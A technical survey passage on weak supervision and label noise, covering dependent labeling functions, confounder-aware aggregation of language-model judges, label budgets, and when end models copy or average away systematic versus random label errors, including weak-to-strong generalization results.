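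### A bias that more unlabeled data cannot remove

In *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021), Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues worked out how much such dependencies degrade the combined labels. In their model, *m* sources vote on every example, and *d* pairs of sources are dependent in a way that makes them agree more often. No source belongs to more than one pair. To estimate a source's accuracy, the basic method picks two other sources at random and applies the formula above. The label model then combines the votes as if all the sources were independent.

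Its expected cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident wrong labels heavily, has four parts:

1. The irreducible error is the uncertainty about the label that remains even if one interprets the votes perfectly.
2. Sampling noise in the votes is the difference between how often each pattern of votes occurs in the sample and how often it really occurs. It enters with a minus sign and shrinks to zero as examples accumulate.
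3. The inference bias is the cost of double counting when the model combines votes. It adds up, over the dependent pairs, how much one source's vote reveals about the other's once the label is known.
4. The parameter estimation error adds up, over the sources, the difference between the true and estimated probabilities of each vote.

True labels help only with the fourth part. With *n* labeled examples, that part is at most about *m*/(2*n*), so it approaches zero as *n* grows. With only unlabeled examples, some of it remains no matter how many there are. Chen and colleagues prove that this remaining bias is at most of order *d*/*m*, multiplied by the strength of the dependencies.

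The ratio comes from counting the bad groupings. A source in a dependent pair is grouped with the other member of that pair with probability 2/(*m* − 1), and there are 2*d* such sources. Each of the *m* sources is also grouped with two that depend on each other with probability of about 2*d*/*m*². Summed over all sources, both effects grow as *d*/*m*. This ratio is an upper limit on the bias, which may be much smaller. When dependent pairs are few, the lower limit that Chen and colleagues prove is only of order *d*²/*m*³.

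Structure learning helps if it finds enough of the pairs. If it finds *d*′ of them and the method avoids using those together, the ratio becomes (*d* − *d*′)/(*m* − 2*d*′). With 20 sources and five pairs, finding three pairs lowers the ratio from 0.25 to 0.14. But with ten sources, all in pairs, it stays at 0.5 until the last pair is found, because avoiding known pairs leaves fewer sources to choose from.

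### Taking the median

Chen and colleagues also propose a simple correction. They apply the formula with every possible pair of partners, rather than one random pair, and take the median estimate.

With ten labeling functions in five dependent pairs, each function's accuracy can be estimated from 36 different pairs of the other functions. Eight of these pairs include the function's own dependent partner and give an estimate that is too high. Four consist of two functions that depend on each other and give an estimate that is too low. The other 24 give the right answer, so with enough data the median of the 36 estimates is right.

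The correction works if neither kind of error makes up half of the estimates. The share that is too high is 2/(*m* − 1), which is below half if there are more than five sources. The share that is too low is below half if *d* is less than (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/4. The number of unlabeled examples required also grows as the weakest dependency gets weaker, at a rate faster than 1/ε², where ε is the strength of that dependency.

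In simulations with ten sources and five dependent pairs, the median removed most of the persistent bias. Its loss levelled off close to the loss from using accuracies estimated from true labels. Neither method reached zero excess loss, because the inference bias remained.

The median doesn't help when every pair is dependent. Suppose ten functions are each 70% accurate and a shared mistake raises *E* for every pair from 0.16 to 0.26. Then all 36 choices of partners for a given function give a rescaled accuracy of √0.26, or 0.51, which corresponds to an accuracy of 75.5%. The median is therefore also 75.5%, and it looks reliable because all 36 estimates agree.

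Chen and colleagues tested the methods on 50,000 IMDb film reviews, 40,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each function voted one way if a review contained a particular word, such as "love", and the other way if it didn't. The combined votes had an F1 of 64.81 using function accuracies estimated by the basic unlabeled method, 68.12 using the median correction, and 71.79 using accuracies estimated from true labels.

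The correction closed a little under half of the gap. Chen and colleagues had expected it to be incomplete, because real keyword functions have many small dependencies instead of a few strong pairs. The scores are for the combined labels, not an end model. Even the best of the three includes double counting, because the labeled data improved only the accuracy estimates.

### Modelling what the judges share

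The median relies on uncorrupted estimates outnumbering corrupted ones. CARE, which Zhao and colleagues developed for panels of language-model judges, instead models the cause of the shared errors. It assumes that each judge's score depends on the answer's true quality and on one or more latent confounders, such as the answer's length.

CARE begins with the sparse and low-rank split that Varma and colleagues used. With one hidden factor, the low-rank matrix is *zz*ᵀ. With two hidden factors, quality and one confounder, it is *qq*ᵀ + *cc*ᵀ, where *q* and *c* list how strongly quality and the confounder, respectively, are tied to each judge.

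We can't recover *q* and *c* from this sum alone, because replacing them with (*q* + *c*)/√2 and (*q* − *c*)/√2 gives the same matrix, and each of these new factors mixes quality with length. Zhao and colleagues deal with this ambiguity in two ways.

CARE-SVD is for numerical scores that roughly follow a joint normal distribution. It assumes that the factors differ in strength and that *q* and *c* are orthogonal, meaning the products of their entries sum to zero across the judges. Only one split of the low-rank matrix then satisfies these assumptions, and its factors are the matrix's eigenvectors. The method treats the strongest factor as quality and weights the judges accordingly.

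CARE-Tensor is for yes-or-no labels and preferences between two answers. It treats quality and the confounder as having two values each, which gives four kinds of answer: good and long, good and short, bad and long, bad and short. It then works as follows:

1. It uses the sparse matrix to divide the judges into three groups, with no direct links between judges in different groups.
2. It takes one judge from each group, multiplies their three scores on each answer, and averages the products over all answers. Repeating this for every such trio fills a three-dimensional table, or tensor.
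3. It splits the tensor into four components, one for each kind of answer. Under mild conditions, a three-dimensional table allows only one such split, unlike a table of pairs.
4. Each component shows how common that kind of answer is and what average score each judge gives it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular answer is of each kind.

The split does not show which two of the four kinds are good. Without labels, CARE-Tensor ranks the kinds by how well their average scores match the strongest factor in the low-rank matrix and treats the top two as good. So both versions can separate factors, but they need an outside assumption to identify which factor is the truth.

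Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public benchmarks, using 11 to 20 open models with up to 14 billion parameters as judges. CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on all six benchmarks with numerical scores. Its largest improvement, 26.8%, was over majority vote on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers, but its error there was only about 8% lower than that of the best existing method.

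The table gives accuracy on the other six benchmarks. The third column shows the best score among six existing methods other than majority vote.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Best other method | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (preferred answer) | 51.7% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU (better answer) | 70.1% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
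| PKU (safer answer) | 69.8% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP (preferred reply) | 62.6% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries (preferred summary) | 60.0% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

One version or the other was best on five of the six. But CARE-SVD did worse than majority vote on three of them, and the two versions differed by 15 points on SHP, so the gains depend on choosing the right version for the task.

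The results also rely on true labels, because Zhao and colleagues set the strength of CARE's penalties using a validation set of 15% of the data, which is 750 labeled items for a benchmark of 5,000. The experiments show that modelling confounders can help a user who has some labels, but not how well CARE works without any.

They also deliberately tested the judges on an error they were likely to share. Earlier work had found that language-model judges often accept a wrong answer that consists of little more than a phrase such as "Thought process:". Majority vote accepted 67% of the wrong answers with that phrase, and CARE-Tensor accepted none. Across the six phrases and symbols tested, CARE-Tensor accepted no wrong answers for two and between 37% and 50% for the other four. Every answer in the test was wrong, so the test can't show whether CARE also rejects more correct answers.

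### When the confounder is stronger than quality

Zhao and colleagues checked CARE's default rule on the six benchmarks with numerical scores by treating each recovered factor as quality in turn. The strongest factor gave the lowest error on all six, though on two of them CARE had found only one factor, so there was a choice to make on only four. On those four, the next-best factor had much higher error. On Yelp reviews, for example, the average error was 0.69 stars with the strongest factor and 0.96 with the next best.

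In another check, they combined ten language models with two human raters and two simple programs, one of which scored answers by length. The second factor was tied mainly to the length program and hardly at all to the humans, which supports reading it as a length confounder. The first factor was tied to both humans (loadings of about 0.34), but more strongly to several of the models (up to 0.80). Noise in individual human ratings may explain the difference, but the same difference would appear if the first factor combined quality with something language models have in common.

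CARE-SVD's default rule, which ranks answers by the strongest factor, fails in simple cases. If ten judges are equally noisy and equally sensitive, but four respond only to quality and six only to length, then length is the strongest factor and CARE-SVD would rank answers by length. Choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly would probably also select length, since it affects more of them. Human ratings would reveal the mistake.

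Zhao and colleagues simulated a similar situation with 36 sources, of which 24 responded only to a confounder, nine only to quality, and three to both. As they strengthened the confounder, the accuracy of CARE-SVD and the standard methods fell toward chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but the researchers gave it the correct division of the sources into three groups and used a small labeled set to identify which components represented quality. So the simulation shows that three-way products can separate a strong confounder from quality, but not that unlabeled data can reveal which of the two is quality.

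CARE also cannot correct for length if all the judges reward it to the same degree. Then *c* is a multiple of *q*, and the covariances show only the combined effect of quality and length. This violates both CARE-SVD's orthogonality assumption and CARE-Tensor's requirement that the four kinds of answer produce sufficiently different patterns of scores.

Zhao and colleagues also bound the error that results when a model ignores confounders and fits a single hidden factor. When the estimated and true lists of judge weights are both scaled to length 1, they differ by at most twice the ratio of the confounders' combined strength to that of quality. The guarantee holds only if this ratio is at most one half, where the bound reaches 1. The largest difference possible is 1.41 when the signs of the two lists are aligned, so the bound is useful only when confounders are much weaker than quality.

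### How many clean labels are enough?

If only true labels can reveal a shared error, the practical question is how many are needed. Chen and colleagues define a data value ratio, the number of unlabeled examples divided by the smallest number of labeled examples that does at least as well. If the label model's assumptions are correct, the ratio is roughly constant, and in their simulations it was below 5. If the model ignores dependencies, the ratio grows in proportion to the amount of unlabeled data, because more unlabeled data doesn't remove the bias and a fixed number of labeled examples can match any amount of it. With the median correction, the ratio grows more slowly.

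The film review experiment shows how few labels can be enough. With 40,000 unlabeled reviews, the basic method scored 64.81 F1 and the corrected method scored 68.12. The table gives F1 scores for a small number of labels, used alone or combined with the corrected estimates.

| Labeled reviews | Labels alone | Labels and 40,000 unlabeled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64.70 | 67.06 |
| 80 | 67.65 | 68.81 |
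| 120 | 68.92 | 69.64 |
| 200 | 69.97 | 70.41 |
| 400 | 70.81 | 71.04 |

Using 40 labels gave about the same F1 as using 40,000 unlabeled reviews with the basic method. Matching the corrected method took between 80 and 120 labels. So few are enough because the labels only have to determine a couple of numbers for each function. From 80 labels on, combining labeled and unlabeled data gave a higher F1 than either alone, but the gain shrank from 1.2 points at 80 labels to 0.2 at 400.

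Li and Cai derive a similar label requirement for choosing how to weight *m* supervisors. If the labels are coded +1 and −1, then with labels for *n* randomly chosen examples, the student's expected squared error exceeds that of the best weights by at most (*m* − 1)/*n*, whatever the student's size. For ten supervisors, 90 labels limit the excess to 0.1 and 900 limit it to 0.01. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

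If we also assume that there are at least three supervisors and that each one's errors are unrelated to what students learn from the others, only one unknown number remains, and the number of correct labels needed no longer grows with *m*. But unlabeled data can't confirm the assumption about errors. In the two-world example, one correct label is enough to tell the worlds apart, because their true values have opposite signs for every input.

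Deciding whether a student will beat its supervisor also takes labeled data, and the amount depends on how different the supervisors are. In simulations by Li and Cai, deciding this for a whole set of supervisors with at most a 10% chance of any mistake took about 100 to 110 labels when the supervisors were copies of one another, whether there were two or 256. When they were unrelated, it took 175 labels for two and 749 for 256. All of these experiments used simulated data, and the theory covers only squared error and students whose predictions are linear in their training labels, so the exact counts may not carry over to fine-tuned language models.

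These label counts are enough to estimate overall accuracies or to choose weights for whole sources, but neither step necessarily corrects an error the sources share. Even with exact accuracies, the label model gets the forty-minute-wait review wrong, because it uses a single accuracy per function for every kind of review. Correcting that label requires clean labels on sarcastic reviews in particular.

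Random sampling is an inefficient way to get labels for rare kinds of examples. Li and Cai show that the loss from never having seen a kind of example with frequency *p* shrinks as (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the probability that *n* random labels include none of that kind. If 1% of reviews are sarcastic, 100 random labels have a 37% chance of including no sarcastic reviews, and 300 have a 5% chance. Collecting ten sarcastic reviews this way takes about 1,000 labels on average.

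## Which label errors does an end model copy, and which does it average away?

An end model copies a labeling error if the error is predictable from the text and copying it improves the fit to the training labels. If most similar reviews have correct labels, a few wrong ones hardly affect what the model learns. If every review of some recognisable kind has the wrong label, the model fits the training data best by getting all of them wrong.

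### Flip rates below one half

The theory of label noise starts from the true label and flips it with some probability, the flip rate. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let the flip rate depend on the input. Let *p* be the chance that a review with a given text is truly positive, and ρ the flip rate for that text. The chance that its training label is positive is

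*p̃* = (1 − ρ) × *p* + ρ × (1 − *p*)

The first term covers positive reviews that keep their label, and the second covers negative reviews whose label flips. Rearranging gives

*p̃* − ½ = (1 − 2ρ) × (*p* − ½)

If the flip rate ρ is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so the training label is more likely positive than negative exactly when the true label is. For example, a 30% flip rate lowers a review's chance of a positive label from 90% to 66%, which is still above one half. So the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the flipped labels also makes the fewest on the true ones. The flip rate can vary from text to text, as long as it is below one half for every text.

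Real classifiers make more errors than the best possible one, and label noise can magnify this excess error. Menon and colleagues prove that a classifier's excess error on the true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess error on the noisy labels, where ρ is the highest flip rate for any text. This factor is 2.5 when ρ is 30% and 10 when ρ is 45%.

This guarantee covers the error rate but not F1, for which the best cutoff is usually not 50%. Suppose the best cutoff for a task is a 30% chance of being positive. On labels flipped at rate ρ, the equivalent cutoff is 30% + 0.4ρ, which is 38% for text with a 20% flip rate and 30% for text with no flips, so no single cutoff on the flipped labels is right for both.

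The 50% cutoff also moves if the chance of a flip depends on the true label. Suppose a function is right on 95% of positive reviews and 65% of negative ones, and its errors are random within each class. A review with a 40% chance of being positive then gets a positive label 59% of the time. The ranking of reviews stays the same, because the chance of a positive label is 0.35 + 0.6*p*, which rises with *p*. Menon and colleagues prove that a broad class of label-dependent noise preserves the ranking, so ROC-AUC is a safer measure than the error rate here.

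### Two ways to be wrong on 30% of reviews

Suppose 30% of reviews are sarcastic complaints. In one dataset, the labels are wrong on a random 30% of all reviews, and in another they are wrong on exactly the sarcastic ones. The table shows how often two classifiers disagree with the labels.

| Classifier | Wrong labels at random | Wrong labels on sarcastic reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Right on every review | 30% | 30% |
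| Wrong on sarcastic reviews, right on the rest | 42% | 0% |

With random errors, a classifier's expected disagreement with the labels is 30% plus 0.4 times its true error rate. More accurate classifiers therefore disagree less with the labels on average. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that this is why choosing the classifier that best fits the noisy labels still works. When the errors fall on sarcastic reviews, the same procedure chooses the classifier that is wrong on 30% of reviews.

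An end model can do worse than its labels. If the flip rate is 60% on half of the reviews and zero on the other half, 30% of the labels are wrong. But the more likely label is wrong for every review in the first half, so the classifier that best fits the labels is wrong on 50% of reviews. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that if flips can depend on the input in any way, the worst-case excess error of every learning method is at least proportional to the average flip rate. Ordinary training already achieves the best guarantee of this kind that is possible without clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

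With more than two classes, it also matters how the wrong labels are distributed. If they spread evenly over *s* other classes, the right answer stays the most common label until the flip rate reaches *s*/(*s* + 1). That threshold is 99% for 100 classes with uniform errors, but 50% if every error goes to the same wrong class. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) likewise finds that the tipping point for class-dependent noise depends on how widely the errors spread, not on the total number of classes.

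This helps explain a result in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), which trained a small transformer to add numbers, then trained it further on its own answers to longer problems. The model held up even with up to 80% of the training answers replaced by random ones. Random answers to a long addition almost never coincide, so the right answer remains the most common. The model's own mistakes did more harm than random answers at a similar level of accuracy, presumably because they recur on the same kinds of problem.

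Image classifiers show a similar gap. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports 61.65% accuracy after training with heavy random mislabeling and 33.39% with systematic mislabeling. According to the paper, this is because random errors push the model's parameters in different directions and largely cancel, while systematic errors all push the same way.

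### Fixed rules leave nothing to average

A labeling function is a fixed program, and so is the label model once its weights are set, so the same text always gets the same label. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that the probability of a flipped label is therefore either 0 or 1 for each text. The guarantee that a model can average away label errors requires a probability below one half, so it fails wherever the label is wrong.

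An end model that reads the same text as the labeling functions can in principle work out each function's vote and combine the votes as the label model does. If nothing restricts it and it fits the training labels perfectly, it returns the label model's output wherever the functions vote. For the forty-minute-wait review, that output is a 95% probability of being positive. Adding unlabeled reviews only brings the end model's output closer to the label model's.

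Lang and colleagues give an example with two rules, one that votes positive on reviews containing "incredible" and one that votes negative on reviews containing "horrible". Suppose the end model is a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word. It then matches every training label, including the wrong ones, and cannot distinguish between reviews that contain neither word.

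The model can therefore correct the rules' errors only if something stops it from fitting the rules exactly. A restricted model treats some different reviews alike, and the share of wrong labels within each such group acts like a flip rate.

Suppose 100 reviews complain of a long wait. Eighty say so plainly, and the functions label them negative. Twenty are sarcastic, and the functions label them positive because of "great" and "friendly". Three end models that differ only in what they can read would learn different things:

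- A model that can't read "great" or "friendly" puts all 100 reviews in one group. The labels there are 80% negative, so it calls all of them negative and corrects the 20 mistakes.
- A model that reads everything separates the 20 reviews that mention both a wait and "great". Their labels are all positive, so it copies the mistakes.
- A model that reads only words of praise and blame groups the 20 with hundreds of sincere compliments, and also calls them positive.

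So a restriction helps only if it groups mislabeled reviews with correctly labeled ones that have the same true label. Hiding the words that trigger the rules is the most direct way to do this, but it can fail. If sarcastic reviews often begin with "Oh", the model can use that word in place of the hidden ones.

Other restrictions work less directly. A model with limited capacity may be unable to express the rule. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights, which discourages reliance on single words. If "incredible" and "masterpiece" always appeared together, a weight of 2 on one of them would give the same score as a weight of 1 on each, but would add 4 to the penalty instead of 2. Spreading the weight lets the rest of a review count against a misleading keyword.

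Pretrained features can have the same effect. Lang and colleagues contrast the bag-of-words model with a linear classifier trained on SentenceBERT vectors, which represent a text's overall meaning. A single keyword is hard to isolate in such a vector, so this classifier can't fit the two rules exactly.

Menon and colleagues' theorem about flip rates assumes a model flexible enough to express the best classifier, and they warn that it may fail for restricted models. They note that, in the worst case, standard training of linear classifiers can do little better than guessing even if the flips are uniformly random. A flexible model averages away random flips but copies errors that follow fixed rules. Restricting the model may correct those errors, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

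### The assumption that hides the problem

The early theory of weak supervision avoided this question by assuming that, given the votes, the true label is independent of the end model's features. Ratner and colleagues justify this by saying that the labeling functions provide enough information to identify the class. Lang and colleagues object that, if so, training an end model would have no benefit, because the votes would already contain all the information the text has about the label.

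The noodle review and the forty-minute-wait review violate the assumption because they have the same votes and can be distinguished only by their text. This causes errors even if the label model's probabilities are accurate on average. Suppose 95 of every 100 reviews with those votes are sincere and five are sarcastic. A label of 95% is then calibrated, but an unrestricted end model learns 95% for all of them and gets the five sarcastic reviews wrong.

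The later guarantee from Fu and colleagues doesn't account for the end model correcting its labels either. Lang and colleagues calculate its error bound for their two-rule example, assuming that the rules err and abstain equally often on both classes. If the labels are wrong on a share α of the reviews they cover, the bound on the end model's error on those reviews is 4α(1 − α). For labels that are 20% wrong, this is 64%. The bound also counts every review without a vote as an error, though random guessing would get half of them right. The bound is valid, but it can't be used to tell whether an end model corrects its labels or makes them worse.

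### What a linear student inherits

Li and Cai give an exact account of copying for a simpler kind of student. The student predicts a number, it trains with squared loss on unlimited data, and its predictions are a weighted sum of fixed features. The best such student is the closest function to its training labels among all those it can represent. This splits the error of any label source into two parts that add up:

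source's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + *A*

The student inherits the part of the error that it can represent and filters out the rest, which it can't learn. If *A* is the error the student would have even with perfect labels, the student beats its source exactly when the filtered part is larger than *A*.

The same amount of source error can leave the student more or less accurate than the source. In one of Li and Cai's examples, *A* is 2 and the source's error is 5, made up of one component of size 4 and another of size 1. If the student can represent only the smaller component, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the source's. If it can represent only the larger one, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher.

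A more accurate source can also be a worse teacher. The following numbers adapt another of their examples. Let *u* be +1 if a review praises the food and −1 if it complains about it. Let *v* be +1 if the reviewer's name has an even number of letters and −1 otherwise. *u* and *v* are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The true score is 3*u*. The student reads the review but not the name, so it can learn multiples of *u* but not of *v*.

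| Source | Prediction | Its squared error | Student learns | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 4*u* + *v* | 2 | 4*u* | 1 |
| Source 2 | 3*u* + 2*v* | 4 | 3*u* | 0 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 3.5*u* + 1.5*v* | 2.5 | 3.5*u* | 0.25 |

Source 1 has half the squared error of source 2, but its exaggeration of the food follows a pattern that the student can learn. Source 2's error depends only on the name, so the student averages it away. Choosing weights to make the combined labels as accurate as possible would put all the weight on source 1. Li and Cai prove that weights chosen this way can make the student's excess error (its error beyond *A*) any number of times larger than the best weights would.

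Adding sources can improve the labels without improving the student. Suppose a third source predicts 4*u* − *v*, which has a squared error of 2, like source 1. Averaging it with source 1 gives 4*u*, which cuts the labels' error from 2 to 1. The student's error stays at 1 because averaging cancels only the *v* terms, which the student would not have copied anyway, and leaves the error that the two sources share.

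In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a source's accuracy and its value to the student model was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when they had structure. We don't know how often accuracy is a poor guide to a source's value in practice.

### Early stopping and limited data

Stopping training early can also keep a linear student from copying errors that it is able to represent. When gradient descent starts from zero, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−λ*t*) of a pattern in its labels after training time *t*, where λ measures how much the corresponding feature varies across examples. At *t* = 5, it has learned 99% of a pattern with λ = 1 and 5% of one with λ = 0.01. The student therefore copies almost all of an error tied to a feature that varies a lot, but little of an error spread over many features that vary only slightly. It also misses most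 of the true signal in those low-variance features.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds the same split between copied and averaged-out errors in high-dimensional linear regression. The student copies its teacher's errors on the patterns it learns. It can surpass the teacher because it suppresses the teacher's random variation on the remaining, weaker patterns. If the teacher's features don't capture part of the truth, the student misses information it could otherwise have learned.

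The benefit can be large when errors are faint and scattered. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks with a fixed random hidden layer, in which a wide student learns from a narrower teacher. If training stops at a suitable time, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. Other stopping times give a smaller improvement or none.

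Limited data can take the place of early stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give teacher and student the same linear model and train both until they fit their data perfectly. The student beats its teacher only if the number of examples the teacher labels lies in an intermediate range, which can be two separate intervals. With too few examples, the student learns too little of the signal, and with too many it reproduces the teacher's noise. That noise was random when the teacher learned it, but the trained teacher is a fixed function, so its mistakes are repeatable. Extra examples can also help in some regimes if the student has more features than the teacher and is wide enough.

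These results are encouraging for errors that come from a teacher's own noisy training, but less so for a shared blind spot, which usually follows a recognisable pattern. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a case closer to a shared blind spot. The data has a minority group, such as cows photographed away from pasture, and a linear student has features that separate the animal from the background better than its teacher's do. If the minority's share is the same in the teacher's labeled data and the student's unlabeled data, the student always beats the teacher once it has enough examples. If the shares differ, the student may not beat the teacher even with unlimited examples, and its advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows.

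*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training on biased weak labels doesn't converge to the true function.

### What linearity leaves out

Li and Cai's result requires that a student trained on a mixture of labels equal the same mixture of students trained separately on each set of labels. This covers a linear classifier on a frozen pretrained network. It also covers early stopping at a time fixed in advance, but not at a time chosen separately for each set of labels. It excludes ordinary fine-tuning, where the network's features change in response to the labels, so one source's labels can alter what the student learns from another's.

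Even for linear students, an error in the labels can cancel an error caused by regularisation. Suppose the true value is always 1 and regularisation halves whatever the student learns. Correct labels then produce a prediction of 0.5, while incorrect labels of 2 produce the correct prediction of 1.

When the student can represent the truth (*A* = 0), its gain over the source equals the average squared difference between their predictions. In the example above, the student of source 1 differs from it by *v*, which has a mean square of 1, so the student's error is lower by 1. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends this connection to other losses. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the set of possible students be convex, which neural networks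 generally violate, and also covers cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a two-layer convolutional network that learns its own features and is trained on labels from a linear model. With abundant data, this student corrects its teacher's labels early in training, but further training can undo the improvement. The proof covers only stylised data made of signals and noise, but it suggests early stopping matters beyond linear models.

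### Neighbours with the right labels

Lang and colleagues' theory of how an end model corrects label errors doesn't assume that the model is linear or that the errors are random. It requires a way to define neighbouring examples, such as paraphrases of the same review, and an end model that usually gives neighbours the same label.

Suppose 100 reviews are truly negative and the labeling functions get 80 of them right. Each of the 20 mislabeled reviews has four neighbours among the 80, and no two share a neighbour. If an end model gives neighbours the same label, it disagrees with one training label in each group of five by calling them all negative, and with four by calling them all positive. A model that minimises disagreement with the training labels therefore corrects all 20 mistakes.

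The formal condition is called expansion. Take any sufficiently large set of correctly labeled reviews in one class on which some possible end model would be right and consistent. The neighbours of that set must include a large enough share of the mislabeled reviews in the class. The constant *c* sets how large: if *c* is 0.8 and the set makes up half of the correctly labeled reviews, its neighbours must include more than 40% of the mislabeled ones. Lang and colleagues then prove that, within each class,

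end model's true error ≤ *D* + α(1 − 3*c*/2) + *R* × 2α/(1 − 2α)

Here *D* is the share of training labels the end model disagrees with, α is the share that are wrong, and *R* is the share of reviews for which the model's prediction differs between neighbours. The theorem applies when α is below one half and *D* and *R* are not too large. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the model disagrees with 20% of all labels, and *R* is zero, the model's error is guaranteed to be at most 16% for *c* = 0.8 and 10% for *c* = 1, compared with 40% without any expansion.

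A model that copies every label has a *D* of zero and a true error of 20%. With *c* = 0.8, the bound allows this only if the model treats neighbours differently on more than 32% of the reviews. A model that is consistent across paraphrases stays below that level, so it can't copy all the mistakes.

A shared blind spot violates the condition because the neighbours of a mislabeled review are mislabeled too. If someone rewrites the forty-minute-wait review but keeps the irony and the friendly words, Service and General still vote positive. If the new version loses the trigger words, it gets no vote, so it provides no evidence against the wrong label. Only a version that states the complaint plainly, such as "we waited forty minutes and the staff were rude", gets the right label. The end model corrects the sarcastic review if its features place it near such plain complaints, and copies the mistake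 if they place it near other sarcasm or sincere praise.

An average over a whole class can hide this problem. If sarcastic reviews are 5% of the negative reviews, the functions can be wrong on all of them while the class as a whole still meets the requirement that α be below one half. Sets smaller than *q* don't have to expand, and *q* can be large enough to exempt a small group. Lang and colleagues allow the theorem to treat parts of a class separately, but α for sarcastic reviews alone would be 100%, so no guarantee would apply to them.

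The condition has had some success as a predictor. On film reviews, Lang and colleagues measured an expansion of 0.85 for one class and 0.50 for the other, and the end model corrected errors in its training labels only for the first. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applied the bound to a model that outlines cell nuclei in brain images. The bound was 0.32, and the model's observed error was 0.17, lower than the error of the automatic labels it was trained on.

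A related bound covers reviews with no votes, and it requires them to have neighbours among both the correctly and the incorrectly labeled reviews. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that keeping only the most confident labels can undermine this bound. Stricter filtering leaves fewer wrong labels but also makes the remaining labeled examples less like the unlabeled ones.

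Checking expansion requires true labels to identify which training labels are wrong. It also requires finding the set that expands least, which is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues retrained the end model on different samples and took the lowest value they found. The true minimum could be lower. A group as rare as sarcastic complaints could fail to expand without affecting the measurement, especially if the labeled sample contains few of them.

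## What do experiments on rule-labeled data show?

In theory, an end model averages out random errors and reproduces errors that follow a pattern it can learn. In *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, Dong, Wang and Shang (2023) built two sets of labels that can test this. Both sets contain the same number of mistakes, but the mistakes come from rules in one set and are random in the other.

### The same error rate with different errors

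Dong and colleagues labeled documents with seed words, a few words per class that a person chooses in advance. Each document receives the class whose seed words appear in it most often. In a collection of posts to online discussion groups, this rule mislabeled a complaint about pointless car options, including power windows, as Computer because "windows" is a seed word for that class. The post's true class is Sports, which includes cars in this collection. The rule also labeled a post about a circuit judge's order on an abortion protest as Science because of the word "circuit", though its true class is Politics.

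For the control, the researchers started with the true labels of the same documents and flipped some at random. They matched the overall error rate, the error rate within each class, and the rate at which documents from each class were mislabeled as each other class. If the seed words mislabeled 5% of Sports posts as Computer, the control also had 5% of Sports posts labeled Computer, but those posts were chosen at random and didn't share the word "windows".

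They then trained BERT, a small language model, on each set and measured the probability it gave each training label. In the control, the labels with high probability were mostly correct. With the seed-word labels, BERT also gave high probability to wrong labels, because it had learned to predict Computer whenever a text contained "windows".

The two sets had the same error rate and the same confusions between classes, which leaves the link between particular words and particular wrong labels as the remaining explanation for the difference. However, the comparison measures how well a trained classifier can spot wrong labels, not how accurate it is on new documents.

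### Hiding the word that triggered the label

If the classifier relies on the seed word, removing the word should make its confidence more useful. Dong and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call seed deletion:

1. Delete from each labeled document the seed words of the class it received.
2. Train a BERT classifier on the shortened documents.
3. Keep the half of the labels in which this classifier is most confident.
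4. Train a classifier on that half, add its most confident predictions on the other documents as new labels, and repeat for five rounds.

Without "windows", the car post is left with words such as "cruise control" and "rear view mirror", which appear mostly in posts labeled Sports. The classifier gives Computer a low probability, so the wrong label is dropped. A post about serial ports on a Mac still looks like a Computer post without the word "mac", so its correct label is kept.

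The table gives the share of documents that the final classifier labeled correctly (micro-F1), averaged over five runs. "All labels" means training without selection. "Ordinary confidence" means selecting half the labels with a classifier that read the full text. The oracle uses the true labels to keep only correct seed-word labels, so it shows how well perfect selection would do.

| Dataset | Classes | Wrong labels | All labels | Ordinary confidence | Seed deletion | Random deletion | Oracle |
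|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT news, coarse | 5 | 11.5% | 87.8 | 88.3 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 97.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups, coarse | 5 | 12.5% | 80.5 | 78.9 | 86.4 | 84.4 | 90.6 |
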